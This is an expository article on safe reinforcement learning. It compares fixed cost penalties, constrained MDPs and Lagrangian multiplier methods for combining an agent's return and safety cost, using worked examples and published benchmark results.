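# Combining return and safety cost into a single score in safe reinforcement learning

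## Return, cost and the two uses of a single number

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some ways of collecting reward do harm. A robot may reach its target sooner by passing too close to a person, and a controller may run a power grid more cheaply by overloading a line. Designers therefore usually give the agent a second signal, called cost, that records unsafe events, and set a limit on how much cost they will accept.

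Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, and a ranking has a single order, so researchers often combine reward and cost into one score. They use the score either to train an agent or to rank trained agents, and the formula has to meet different requirements for each use.

### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, the benchmark that made separate reward and cost signals common. In its Goal task, a small robot moves about a flat floor and has to enter a marked circle. Once it does, a new goal circle appears somewhere else and the rest of the layout stays the same. The floor also has circular hazards, which the robot can drive through because they have no physical substance. When a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, driving straight through it is quicker than going around.

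A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the robot taking each available action in each state. Training changes the policy, and a finished agent is a policy that no longer changes. An episode is one run of the task, which in Ray and colleagues' experiments lasts 1,000 steps and starts from a new random layout. At each step t, the environment gives a reward r_t and a cost c_t. The reward is a bonus for moving towards the goal, with more for reaching it. The cost is 1 if the robot did something unsafe in that step and 0 if it did not.

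Adding up each signal over an episode, and averaging over the episodes that the policy would produce, gives the two quantities on which everything else depends:

- return: R = average of (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H)
- cost: C = average of (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_H)

where H is the number of steps in an episode. A cost of 24 means that the robot spends, on average, 24 of its 1,000 steps doing something unsafe.

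Papers differ in how they add up return and cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses plain sums, as Ray and colleagues do. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, uses discounted sums for both, in which an event t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where γ is below 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost its own discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a hazard that the robot enters at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one that it enters at the start. The discounted total of a 0-or-1 cost also cannot exceed 100, however long the episode runs, so a limit of 25 on that total is a different requirement from a limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000.

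In planning and control theory, "cost" often means reward with the sign reversed, so fuel and time count as costs. In safe reinforcement learning it covers only safety penalties, and fuel, if it matters, goes into the reward. The designer decides which concerns count as safety costs. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems from industrial planning, subtracts a penalty for unmet electricity demand from the reward in its generator scheduling problem. In its problem of deciding where to build generators, unmet demand is a safety cost instead. The return may therefore already combine several concerns before anyone combines it with C.

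### The constrained problem

The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework that Altman set out in 1999. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost and a limit d, the task is to

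maximise R subject to C ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if its cost C is at most the limit d, and the feasible policies form the feasible set. The best policy is the one in that set with the highest return. Safety Gym supplies the costs, and users choose the limit. Ray and colleagues merged all their safety requirements into one cost and set d = 25, or 2.5 per cent of the steps in an episode.

The limit applies to average cost, so it is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls the guarantee statistical, meaning that it keeps the expected cost down over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations. For example, a robot that spends exactly 24 steps inside hazards in every episode has the same expected cost, C = 24, as one that avoids hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spends 240 steps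 inside them in the tenth. Both are feasible at d = 25, so the CMDP constraint does not distinguish between them.

Other definitions of safety do distinguish the two robots, but which one counts as safer depends on the definition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts the CMDP limit with a chance constraint, which requires that a whole episode pass without an unsafe state with at least a stated probability. At 90 per cent, the second robot passes and the first fails. Ray and colleagues mention a limit on the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes. If that fraction is a tenth, the average is 24 for the first robot and 240 for the second, so the first is safer by this measure. Neither robot meets the strictest requirement in the review, which is safety at every step. No score computed from R and C alone can reflect these differences,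 because R and C already leave out how the cost is spread across episodes.

Ray and colleagues limit cost instead of minimizing it because, they argue, safety requirements generally saturate. Once a system meets the requirement, reducing cost further no longer makes it meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a temperature that must stay below the point where a vessel fails. It is less obviously right for a robot near people, where 5 unsafe steps per episode are presumably better than 24, even if someone has declared 25 acceptable. Much of the disagreement over single scores is about whether cost below the limit should still count.

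### Training objective and ranking score

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of any single score. A performance metric J assigns each policy a real number, and a policy with a higher number is better according to J. Every such metric therefore ranks all policies and determines which are best, and different metrics typically produce different rankings. A training objective and a ranking score both have this form, but a formula that works as one may not work as the other.

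A training objective is a number that the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase. Training starts from a poor policy, so the objective has to give a higher score to a slightly less bad policy, or the algorithm has no direction in which to improve. The objective can also contain hints, such as Safety Gym's bonus for moving towards the goal. The designers want the robot to reach the goal, and the bonus helps it learn how.

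People use a ranking score to decide which trained agent is better. The score doesn't need to include hints that help an agent learn, but it must mean the same thing for every agent compared, and it should rank them in an order that someone with a stake in the task would accept.

Reward shaping, which adds hints to the reward to guide learning, can turn a decent training signal into a poor ranking score. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 publications on autonomous driving that they reviewed. One of those publications penalised lane changes, which may well encourage steady driving early in training but also lowers the score of a car that changes lanes to get further away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers define the true reward separately from the shaping reward and report the total of each. They also warn that careless shaping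 can damage training, since it may change which policy is optimal while appearing to speed up learning.

A training objective also can't be used to compare agents once it differs between them. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) changed the reward function in two of its five experiments, so it could no longer use reward to measure success across experiments. It instead used a success rate, the share of training episodes in which the agent reached a desirable state of the climate model, which does not depend on how the reward is defined. The same problem arises in safe reinforcement learning whenever two teams weight cost differently. An agent with return 24 and cost 24 scores 21.6 if each unit of cost subtracts a tenth of a point, and 0 if it subtracts a whole point, even though its behavior is identical in both cases.

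A score can also be useful for comparing algorithms but poor for training them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) compares algorithms by a safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without violating any constraint. The count has a clear meaning and stays comparable when a change in the environment alters the achievable reward. But it would be hard to learn from as the only training signal, because an agent that had never reached the goal without a violation would get zero for every attempt, whether it had just missed the goal or had driven in circles.

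In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) makes it a rule of good practice to separate reward, which is the training signal, from the metrics people use to judge the system. In one of Bista's examples, an agent that controls a communication network earns reward for fast service and high throughput and loses some for the energy it uses. The code records excessive delay, lost data and a nearly empty battery separately, as costs. Bista wants a final report to include the delays and violations as well as the total reward.

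In practice, the two uses overlap a little. Researchers train many versions of an agent with different settings and keep the one that does best on some score. The score is used only for ranking, since the learning algorithm never uses it, but it still influences which agent they end up with. If reckless agents score higher, a team that tries enough settings will end up with a reckless agent even though the training objective was sound.

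### Five policies

Suppose five robots have finished training on the Goal task, where the cost limit is d = 25. Their averages, invented for this example, are below.

| Policy | Behaviour | Return R | Cost C | Feasible at d = 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drives straight at each goal, through any hazard | 30 | 60 | No |
| B | Cuts across the edges of hazards | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| C | Keeps well away from hazards | 14 | 5 | Yes |
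| D | Stands still | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| E | Goes round most hazards | 17 | 15 | Yes |

Only A exceeds the limit. D is feasible because its robot never moves and so never drives into a hazard, and the constraint C ≤ d does not require it to achieve anything. B is feasible by one unit, but it could still fail a test, because evaluators can only estimate C from test episodes. If B's unsafe steps per episode have a standard deviation of 15, an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 4.7, and roughly two in five such tests would put B above the limit.

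One policy dominates another if it has at least as much return and at most as much cost, and is strictly better on one of the two. Dominance is the only comparison that doesn't require deciding how much safety is worth, as long as more return and less cost are both desirable. From lowest to highest cost, the policies are D, C, E, B and A, with returns of 0, 14, 17, 24 and 30. Every policy with more return also has more cost, so none of the five dominates another.

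The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and in this table it contains all five. A sixth policy with return 13 and cost 20 would fall outside it, since C has a higher return at a quarter of the cost. A policy with return 26 and cost 20 would join the frontier and displace B. Membership depends on which policies are compared, so it is little evidence of what a better algorithm could achieve. It doesn't depend on the cost limit or on whether a policy is useful, so the frontier includes A, which is infeasible, and D, which is useless.

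Definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. Ramanujam and colleagues count an algorithm as Pareto-efficient if no other has both higher reward and lower violation. By that wording, B does not rule out a policy with return 24 and cost 30, because the two returns are equal. Under the definition above, B dominates that policy.

Each of the five is best under some simple rule. A is best if only return counts, and D is best if only cost counts. Under the CMDP, the best choice is B when the cost limit d is 25, E when it is 20, and C when it is 10. The table gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over another. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* notes that whether slightly more cost is acceptable for more reward is generally unclear and depends on the task.

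Even with a fixed limit, the CMDP doesn't give a full ranking. It identifies B as the best but leaves the other four unranked. It doesn't determine whether A, which does the most work but exceeds the limit by 35, is better than D, which never moves. Nor does it determine whether E's extra return of 3 over C is worth 10 more unsafe steps when both are well inside the limit. A single score is attractive because it answers all such questions at once. Ramanujam and colleagues object that merging the two objectives in this way can hide the trade-off between them. For example, if each unit of cost in the table subtracts one sixth of a point, A and B both score 20, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell that B keeps to the limit while A's cost is more than twice the limit.

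## Subtracting cost at a fixed rate

The simplest single score is a weighted sum, which takes a fixed number of points off the return for every unit of cost:

score = R − βC

The penalty coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the score for each unit of cost. In the Goal task, β = 0.5 means that each step inside a hazard cancels half a point of return, so a detour improves the score only if it loses the robot less than half a point of return for each unsafe step it avoids. The designer chooses β before training starts and keeps it fixed. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the score without modification, with r_t − βc_t replacing r_t as the reward at each step. Summed over each episode and averaged across episodes, these rewards equal R − βC.

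The formula does not include the cost limit d, so a designer who wants an agent to stay below the limit has to find a value of β that happens to produce that behavior.

### Which policy wins at each price

The scores of the five robots at four different prices are as follows, with the highest in each column in bold.

| Policy | R | C | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
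| A | 30 | 60 | **24** | 0 | −30 | −270 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 21.6 | **12** | 0 | −96 |
| C | 14 | 5 | 13.5 | 11.5 | **9** | −11 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| E | 17 | 15 | 15.5 | 9.5 | 2 | −58 |

As the rate β rises, the highest score passes from A to B, then to C and finally to D. Each change occurs at the β where the two scores are equal. A and B tie when 30 − 60β = 24 − 24β, so β = 6/36, or 0.167. A earns 6 more points than B by spending 36 more steps in hazards, which is a sixth of a point per step, so B scores higher than A whenever β exceeds that. B earns 10 more points than C with 19 more unsafe steps, so they tie at 10/19, or 0.526. C earns 14 more points than D with 5 more unsafe steps, so they tie at 2.8. Above 2.8, D, the robot that stands still, scores highest.

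With a limit of 25, the designer wants B, and training produces it for any β between 0.167 and 0.526. A lower β would produce A, which breaks the limit. A β just above this range would produce C, which gives up 10 points of return to reduce a cost that was already acceptable. The weighted sum keeps rewarding cost reductions below the limit, although Ray and colleagues think these no longer improve safety in any useful sense.

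When used to rank policies, the same formula produces some odd ties. At β = 1, B and D both score 0, so the best policy under the limit ties with a robot that never moves. At β = 0.5, D ties with A instead.

The window also scales with the units of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, all the returns grow tenfold and the switching points become 1.67, 5.26 and 28. A coefficient of 0.5, which used to favour B, now favours A, although the robots and the hazards are the same. The requirement C ≤ 25 is unaffected because it is in units of cost alone.

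### The policy that no price selects

E does not have the highest score in any column, and no other value of β would put it first. It scores higher than C only if 17 − 15β > 14 − 5β, which requires β below 0.3, and higher than B only if 17 − 15β > 24 − 24β, which requires β above 0.778. No β satisfies both conditions. Yet E is the best feasible policy for every cost limit from 15 up to just under 24.

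Plotting the five policies with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis shows why. For a given β, all points with the same score lie on a straight line of slope β, and a higher line means a higher score. The best policy is therefore the last one the line touches as it moves up. That policy is always a corner of the convex hull, which is the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points. The upper edge of the hull runs from D to C to B to A, and its three segments have slopes of 2.8, 0.526 and 0.167, which are the switching points. At a cost of 15, the segment between C and B is at a return of 19.3. E has a return of only 17 at that cost, so it lies below the hull's upper edge and no β makes it the best policy, even though all five policies are on the Pareto frontier.

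*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a case in which minimising the weighted sum never produces a useful answer. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise a loss, cos x, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the best permitted x has sin x = 0.6 and a loss of 0.8. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x for some coefficient c. This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at an end of the range. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is well below the limit but the loss is the worst possible.

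Setting c to 0.75, the problem's Lagrange multiplier, still gives the infeasible end. The multiplier seems a natural choice because it is how much the loss would fall per unit if the limit were loosened slightly near the correct answer. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this value would work if the loss and the constraint were both convex (bowl-shaped), but neural networks rarely satisfy that condition.

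In reinforcement learning the dent matters less than this example suggests, because an agent can mix policies. Suppose a robot chooses a policy at random before each episode, B with probability 10/19 and C otherwise. Its average cost is exactly 15 and its average return is 19.3. The CMDP limits only average cost, so the mixture is feasible at d = 15, and it dominates E. If mixtures are allowed, the hull is the true frontier, so it doesn't matter that the weighted sum never selects E.

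Subtracting cost at a fixed rate still does not single out the mixture with a cost of 15. At β = 10/19, policy B, policy C and every mixture of the two score 11.4, so a learner that maximizes the score could just as well settle on B, which has a cost of 24. The mixture also spends an average of 24 steps in hazards in more than half of its episodes. A designer who cares about each episode, not only the long run, may well prefer E.

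Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested both points in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, killing a harmless creature is an easy way to get food but counts as a violation. They trained agents with four methods, including a weighted sum with five different weights, and plotted average return against average violations. All four methods fell on the same frontier. Singh and colleagues expected this because average return and average violations depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and every point on such a frontier is optimal for some weighting.

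The lowest weight subtracted 1 point for each creature killed, while a kill earned about 2.5 points, so the agent still had a reason to kill. It did so in 76 per cent of individual episodes, compared with 95 per cent for an agent with no penalty. In the worst tenth of its episodes, it killed 2.20 creatures on average. Singh and colleagues trained another agent to stay within a budget of one violation per episode. That agent averaged 1.04 violations in its worst tenth, and its return was 34.2, compared with 35.3 for the penalised agent.

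Part of that gap comes from the weight rather than the method, since the penalised agent also had almost twice as many violations per step overall. Another agent trained on the weighted sum, with a return of 32.9, averaged 1.18 in its worst tenth. The evidence that a fixed weight concentrates harm in a few episodes is therefore modest, although the formula allows it.

### Setting the price before training

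Ray and colleagues argued against fixed penalties in 2019, when they proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. They argue that a designer can't tell before training which coefficient will produce the desired level of safety. No general formula converts a requirement such as "at most 25 unsafe steps" into a β. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. The switching points above were easy to calculate only because the table already listed the returns and costs of the five robots, which a designer would not have before training.

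A coefficient that works for one task is also hard to reuse in another, because it expresses harm in points of a particular reward. A point for assembling one product may represent a different amount of work from a point for assembling another. Ray and colleagues point out that a rule against physically striking a human makes sense whatever a robot is building. A cost function for that rule, and a limit on it, can therefore be reused more easily across tasks.

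Their other objection is about the agent's behavior during training. Even if β is set so that the best-scoring policy avoids hazards, the agent starts with a bad policy and has to improve it. Suppose training takes 10,000 episodes, during which the robot's cost per episode falls steadily from 60 to 24. The robot ends up with policy B, which is feasible, but by then it has spent 420,000 steps inside hazards. The final policy's score doesn't include those steps. They hardly matter in a simulator, but they do matter if the robot learns in a real building.

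This second objection also applies to a CMDP, which describes only which finished policies are acceptable. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a CMDP does not by itself specify how to satisfy the constraints during exploration. Replacing the fixed rate with a limit gives people something to check each training episode against, but the algorithm still has to keep the agent within that limit.

Ray and colleagues cite three papers from 2017 and 2018 as evidence that both problems occur in practice. Their own experiments compared agents that ignored cost with agents trained by constrained methods, and did not include an agent with a fixed penalty.

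### A fixed price in six Doom tasks

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) did include one. HASARD is a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty, in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. The main experiments ran for 500 million steps and used five random seeds. The basic learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used and does not account for cost. PPOCost is the same algorithm with the cost subtracted from the reward. Tomilin and colleagues set the cost coefficient to 1, which they describe as arbitrary, and report the return before the subtraction.

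In the task Remedy Rush, the same coefficient led to very different behavior at different levels. The agent collects health items worth 1, 3 or 6 points each and should avoid harmful items, which each add 1 to the cost. The cost limit is 5. At level 1, PPOCost collected many health items but exceeded the limit, with a return of 28.21 and a cost of 6.75. Level 2 has 60 harmful items instead of 40 and 20 of the 1-point health items instead of 30, and the lights sometimes go out. There, PPOCost learned to do almost nothing, with a return of 0.01 and a cost of 0.03, and it did the same at level 3.

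A rate of 5 is too high for the five robots, but other results in the same table show that a rate of 1 is not too high for level 2. P3O, one of the constrained methods in the benchmark, had a return of 31.91 and a cost of 4.85 at that level. Subtracting 1 per harmful item gives it a score of about 27, while PPOCost's idle agent scored slightly below zero. PPOCost therefore did badly even by the measure it was trained on. It also scored lower at level 1, with 21.5 against 33.1 for P3O, which had a return of 37.90 and a cost of 4.78.

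The agent likely learns to stand still before it can learn to tell the items apart. Early in training it wanders about and picks up whatever it touches, and at level 2 far more of that is harmful. Standing still is the quickest way to stop losing points, but an agent that stands still doesn't get the experience it needs to learn which items are harmful. Ray and colleagues described this failure when they wrote that a severe penalty might prevent learning altogether. Calculating switching points would not have predicted it, because the calculation is based on finished policies and the assumption that training finds the best one.

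Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOCost at level 1 of every task with coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Each cell gives the return and then the cost, as published.

| Task, level 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 16.40 / 9.09 | 3.86 / 1.64 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture | 128.61 / 92.23 | 42.30 / 19.13 | 25.93 / 6.00 | 17.64 / 2.12 |
| Remedy Rush | 94.94 / 50.49 | 57.04 / 23.06 | 18.30 / 6.03 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
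| Collateral Damage | 109.61 / 41.34 | 86.67 / 33.23 | 64.79 / 24.60 | 30.41 / 8.55 |
| Precipice Plunge | 609.65 / 408.35 | 441.61 / 399.14 | 196.93 / 2.29 | 203.46 / 1.20 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 35.27 / 13.25 | 27.93 / 10.28 | 18.39 / 6.37 | 0.57 / 0.20 |

The returns in the first column are probably wrong. In all six tasks they are higher than those of plain PPO, which Tomilin and colleagues treat as the upper bound. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent earns points by descending into a cave, plain PPO had a return of 243.42, and a penalised agent seems unlikely to have descended two and a half times as far.

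The published returns may be too high because the code subtracted only a tenth or a half of the cost, then added back all of it to recover the original return. Subtracting the difference gives 242.1 and 242.0 for Precipice Plunge at coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5, just below plain PPO. The corrected returns for the other five tasks at 0.1 are also below plain PPO's. This explanation fits the numbers closely, but it is an inference from the published figures. It doesn't affect the costs.

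The costs alone show that a coefficient transfers poorly between environments. At level 1 of Remedy Rush, Collateral Damage and Detonator's Dilemma, the best constrained method had a final cost close to 5. With a coefficient of 1, PPOCost had a cost above 5 in all three. With a coefficient of 2, it was nearly idle in Remedy Rush and Detonator's Dilemma but still had a cost of 8.55 in Collateral Damage. No coefficient Tomilin and colleagues tried produced a useful agent with a cost below 5 in any of the three.

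Repeating a run with the same coefficient did not reliably produce the same agent either. In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs cost for overloading itself. With a coefficient of 1, its return at level 1 was 5.47 in the main experiments and 0.13 in the sweep.

PPOCost was still the best method within the limit in two cases. At level 1 of Precipice Plunge, it had a return of 237.72 and a cost of 0.69, compared with 231.53 and 43.91 for the best constrained method within the limit. At level 2 of Armament Burden, PPOCost had a return of 7.59 and a cost of 6.20, compared with 4.24 and 99.59 for plain PPO.

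Return and cost hardly conflict in these two tasks. The cave in Precipice Plunge has a staircase, so an agent can reach the bottom without getting hurt. Plain PPO jumps instead, which adds 5.7 points of return and 475 units of cost. The staircase scores higher than the jump at any rate above 0.012, and higher than standing still at any rate up to about 345. That range is so wide that an arbitrary choice of 1 was very likely to fall inside it. In Armament Burden, carrying too much also slows the agent down, so the penalty presumably helped the agent deliver more by discouraging overloading.

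Even a wide window doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the higher-scoring behavior. At a coefficient of 0.5, far above 0.012, the agent in the sweep kept jumping and had a cost of 399. On the corrected figures, its combined score was about 42, while taking the stairs would have scored about 237.

PPOCost can satisfy a safety budget, as the two good cases from Tomilin and colleagues show, so their conclusion that no amount of tuning can make it satisfy a given budget is too strong. But the budget plays no part in its training, so nobody can tell in advance whether PPOCost will satisfy it. Methods with adjustable coefficients can also produce idle agents. In a version of Remedy Rush with much harsher consequences for any violation, PPOCost and a constrained method with an adjustable coefficient both had a return of 0.01.

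### Searching for the coefficient

In practice, one can train several agents with different coefficients and keep a good one. Ramirez and colleagues measured how long this takes in a simple case outside reinforcement learning. They wanted a network that recognises handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active, so they penalised the active share. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5 per cent active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3 per cent. They then repeatedly halved the range between these coefficients on a logarithmic scale. After five more training runs, they reached 50.5 per cent at a coefficient of 0.221, which was slightly over the limit but within their tolerance of one percentage point.

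Seven runs are practical for a small network but much less so for a large one. The experiment provides less evidence about the other harm that Ramirez and colleagues describe, that too high a coefficient wastes performance. Accuracy on the training data was between 99.96 and 100 per cent in all seven runs, so the networks that overshot the requirement lost almost no accuracy.

Ramirez and colleagues' second experiment does show a loss. A simple classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. Of 20 coefficients tested between 0 and 100, the 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or lower. The next, 2.15, raised it to 75 per cent but reduced accuracy to 74 per cent, whereas a classifier exactly at the requirement can reach 84 per cent. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training settled at 1.83, between two of the values in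 the sweep. They accept that a finer sweep might well find a fixed coefficient that works. Even if workable coefficients exist, their range can be narrow enough for a reasonable search to miss.

They also have an objection that would remain even if the search took no effort. Relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision that other people can question. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Among the five robots, for example, the best policy at β = 0.2 is B, with a score of 19.2. If a team lowers β to 0.15, the best policy is A, with a score of 21. A progress report that gave only the score would show an improvement, even though the number of unsafe steps had risen from 24 to 60.

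A designer can calculate safe values for the coefficients in one class of problem, which partly answers Ray and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that must reach a target without entering a forbidden state, while using as little fuel or time as possible. An episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the target or enters a forbidden state.

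Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and a safe trip never uses more than 50 units of fuel. If breaking the rule subtracts more than 10 points and each unit of fuel subtracts less than 0.2 points, every safe arrival scores above zero and every violation scores below zero. An agent that runs out of time can't score above zero either. The policy with the highest score is then also the best policy that obeys the rule. Ni and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

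The result applies only if chance plays no part in how the system moves and the reward contains no hints, such as points for getting closer to the target. The designer also has to know the most fuel that a safe trip could need. Ni and colleagues find this before the calculation by training agents on two easier versions of the problem.

The main requirement is that violations never happen, which means a cost limit of zero. For the five robots, any β above 2.8 enforces this limit, and the result is D, which stands still. The method is useful when some zero-cost policy also performs the task. It does not help with a limit such as 25, where the designer accepts some cost and wants to use that allowance.

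### When the price is known

Subtracting cost at a fixed rate is right when the harm has a known exchange rate with the reward. Suppose the hazards in the Goal task are patches of carpet, and each step a robot spends on one causes wear that costs the owner 0.3 points to repair. Then β is 0.3 and doesn't need to be searched for. B scores 16.8, C and E both score 12.5, and A scores 12, so B is the best robot and the owner doesn't need a cost limit. With a limit of d = 20, the CMDP would choose E, and the owner would be 4.3 points worse off.

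The dent in the frontier is no longer a fault in this case. Changing from E to B adds 7 points of return and 9 steps on the carpet, and the wear from those steps subtracts only 2.7 points. E is therefore worse than B at this rate, so the weighted sum does not select it. Failing to select E is a defect only if the real requirement was the limit of 15 and the rate was a substitute for it.

Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements. They say a penalty may be the better choice for a soft preference, or for a quantity with no clear threshold, where a strict limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. They also concede that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. They object to using a penalty for convenience when the requirement is fixed.

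The exchange rate β has to hold for every unit of harm, which is a demanding condition. A single β subtracts as much for the fortieth unsafe step as for the first, however the steps are spread over episodes. Worn carpet and wasted electricity nearly meet this condition. Singh and colleagues give power and bandwidth budgets as examples where good episodes make up for bad ones, so the average is the right thing to measure. They contrast these with harm to a living creature, which good behavior in a later episode does not undo.

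## Multipliers that adjust during training

A designer who knows the cost limit d but not how heavily to weight cost can let the training algorithm set the coefficient. The algorithm starts with a low coefficient, raises it while the agent's cost is above d, and lowers it when the cost falls below d. Researchers call this adjustable coefficient a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Unlike the fixed coefficient β, λ depends on d, so the limit influences what the agent learns.

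### From a limit to a score

Lagrangian methods, as these algorithms are known, train the agent on the score

L = R − λ(C − d)

which subtracts λ points for each unit of cost above the limit and adds λ points for each unit below it. The formula comes from treating the constrained problem as a contest between two players. The first player chooses a policy and wants L to be high. The second sees that policy, chooses any λ of zero or more, and wants L to be low.

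If the policy exceeds the limit, C − d is positive, and the second player can push L down without end by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, raising λ can't lower L, so the second player chooses zero and L equals R. An infeasible policy therefore scores minus infinity and a feasible one scores its return. The first player's best choice is the solution of the CMDP:

max over policies of (min over λ ≥ 0 of L) = the highest R with C ≤ d

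An algorithm can't learn from this score directly, because a policy one step over the limit scores the same as a policy 100 steps over. Lagrangian methods swap the order:

min over λ ≥ 0 of (max over policies of L)

This is the dual problem. For a given λ, the inner part is ordinary training on the weighted sum R − λC, because the remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. The outer part is a search over a single number, λ.

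Swapping the order of maximizing over policies and minimizing over λ can change the answer. For any λ ≥ 0, the best feasible policy's L is at least its return, so the maximum of L over all policies is never below the best feasible return. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this maximum. The duality gap is the difference between the resulting value and the best feasible return.

For the five robots with d = 25, the highest L is 30 at λ = 0, 26.5 at 0.1, 24.17 at 1/6, 24.5 at 0.5 and 34 at 1. The value at 1/6, where A and B tie, is the smallest possible for any λ. The best feasible robot, B, has a return of 24, which is 0.17 lower. Choosing the policy at random before each episode can close this gap. Using A in one episode out of 36 and B in the rest gives an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of 24.17.

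### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Solving the inner problem completely for every λ would mean training a new agent each time. PPO-Lagrangian instead changes the policy and λ a little in each round. A round has five steps:

1. The robot runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, for example 20 episodes of 1,000 steps.
2. The algorithm averages the cost of those episodes to estimate C.
3. It replaces λ with λ + η(C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The learning rate η sets how fast λ moves.
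4. For every action the robot took, it estimates two advantages. The reward advantage is how much more return the action leads to than the robot's usual behavior from the same state, and the cost advantage is how much more cost.
5. It combines them as (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ), then makes actions with a positive result more likely and actions with a negative result less likely.

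Suppose η is 0.005 and λ starts at 0. The robot can take a shortcut through a hazard, an action with a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 2. The four rounds below use invented costs and, for simplicity, keep both advantages constant.

| Round | Measured C | λ before | λ after | Combined advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.175 | 0.300 | 0 |
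| 3 | 38 | 0.300 | 0.365 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.365 | 0.340 | −0.06 |

In round 1, the cost is 35 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.005 × 35 = 0.175. The shortcut is still worth taking at that value of λ, so the algorithm makes it more likely. By round 3, λ is high enough that the algorithm makes the shortcut less likely. In round 4, the cost is 5 below the limit and λ starts to fall, but it is still above 0.3, so the algorithm continues to make the shortcut less likely.

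Dividing the score by 1 + λ keeps the size of the policy update steady. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that a large λ otherwise causes overly large changes to the policy, which can destabilise learning. The division makes the weights on reward and cost sum to 1, so they are 0.77 and 0.23 at λ = 0.3, and 0.1 and 0.9 at λ = 9. It doesn't change which policy is best at a given λ, because it scales every policy's score by the same factor.

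Stooke and colleagues also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost. A single network that predicted r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed.

The same learning rate can change λ by different amounts in different implementations. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives an example with a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. Under the simple rule in step 3, λ would rise to 0.876. SafePO instead uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Adam's first step is about 0.035 however large the violation is, so λ rises only to about 0.036.

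### The zero-duality-gap theorem

The gap for the five robots closed once they could mix policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, given three assumptions. The rewards and costs must be bounded. At least one policy must keep strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The agent must also be free to use any policy, including those that choose randomly between actions.

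The result isn't obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy. In the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, no multiplier led to a useful answer because the problem lacked the right shape. The proof avoids this difficulty by representing each policy as its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action.

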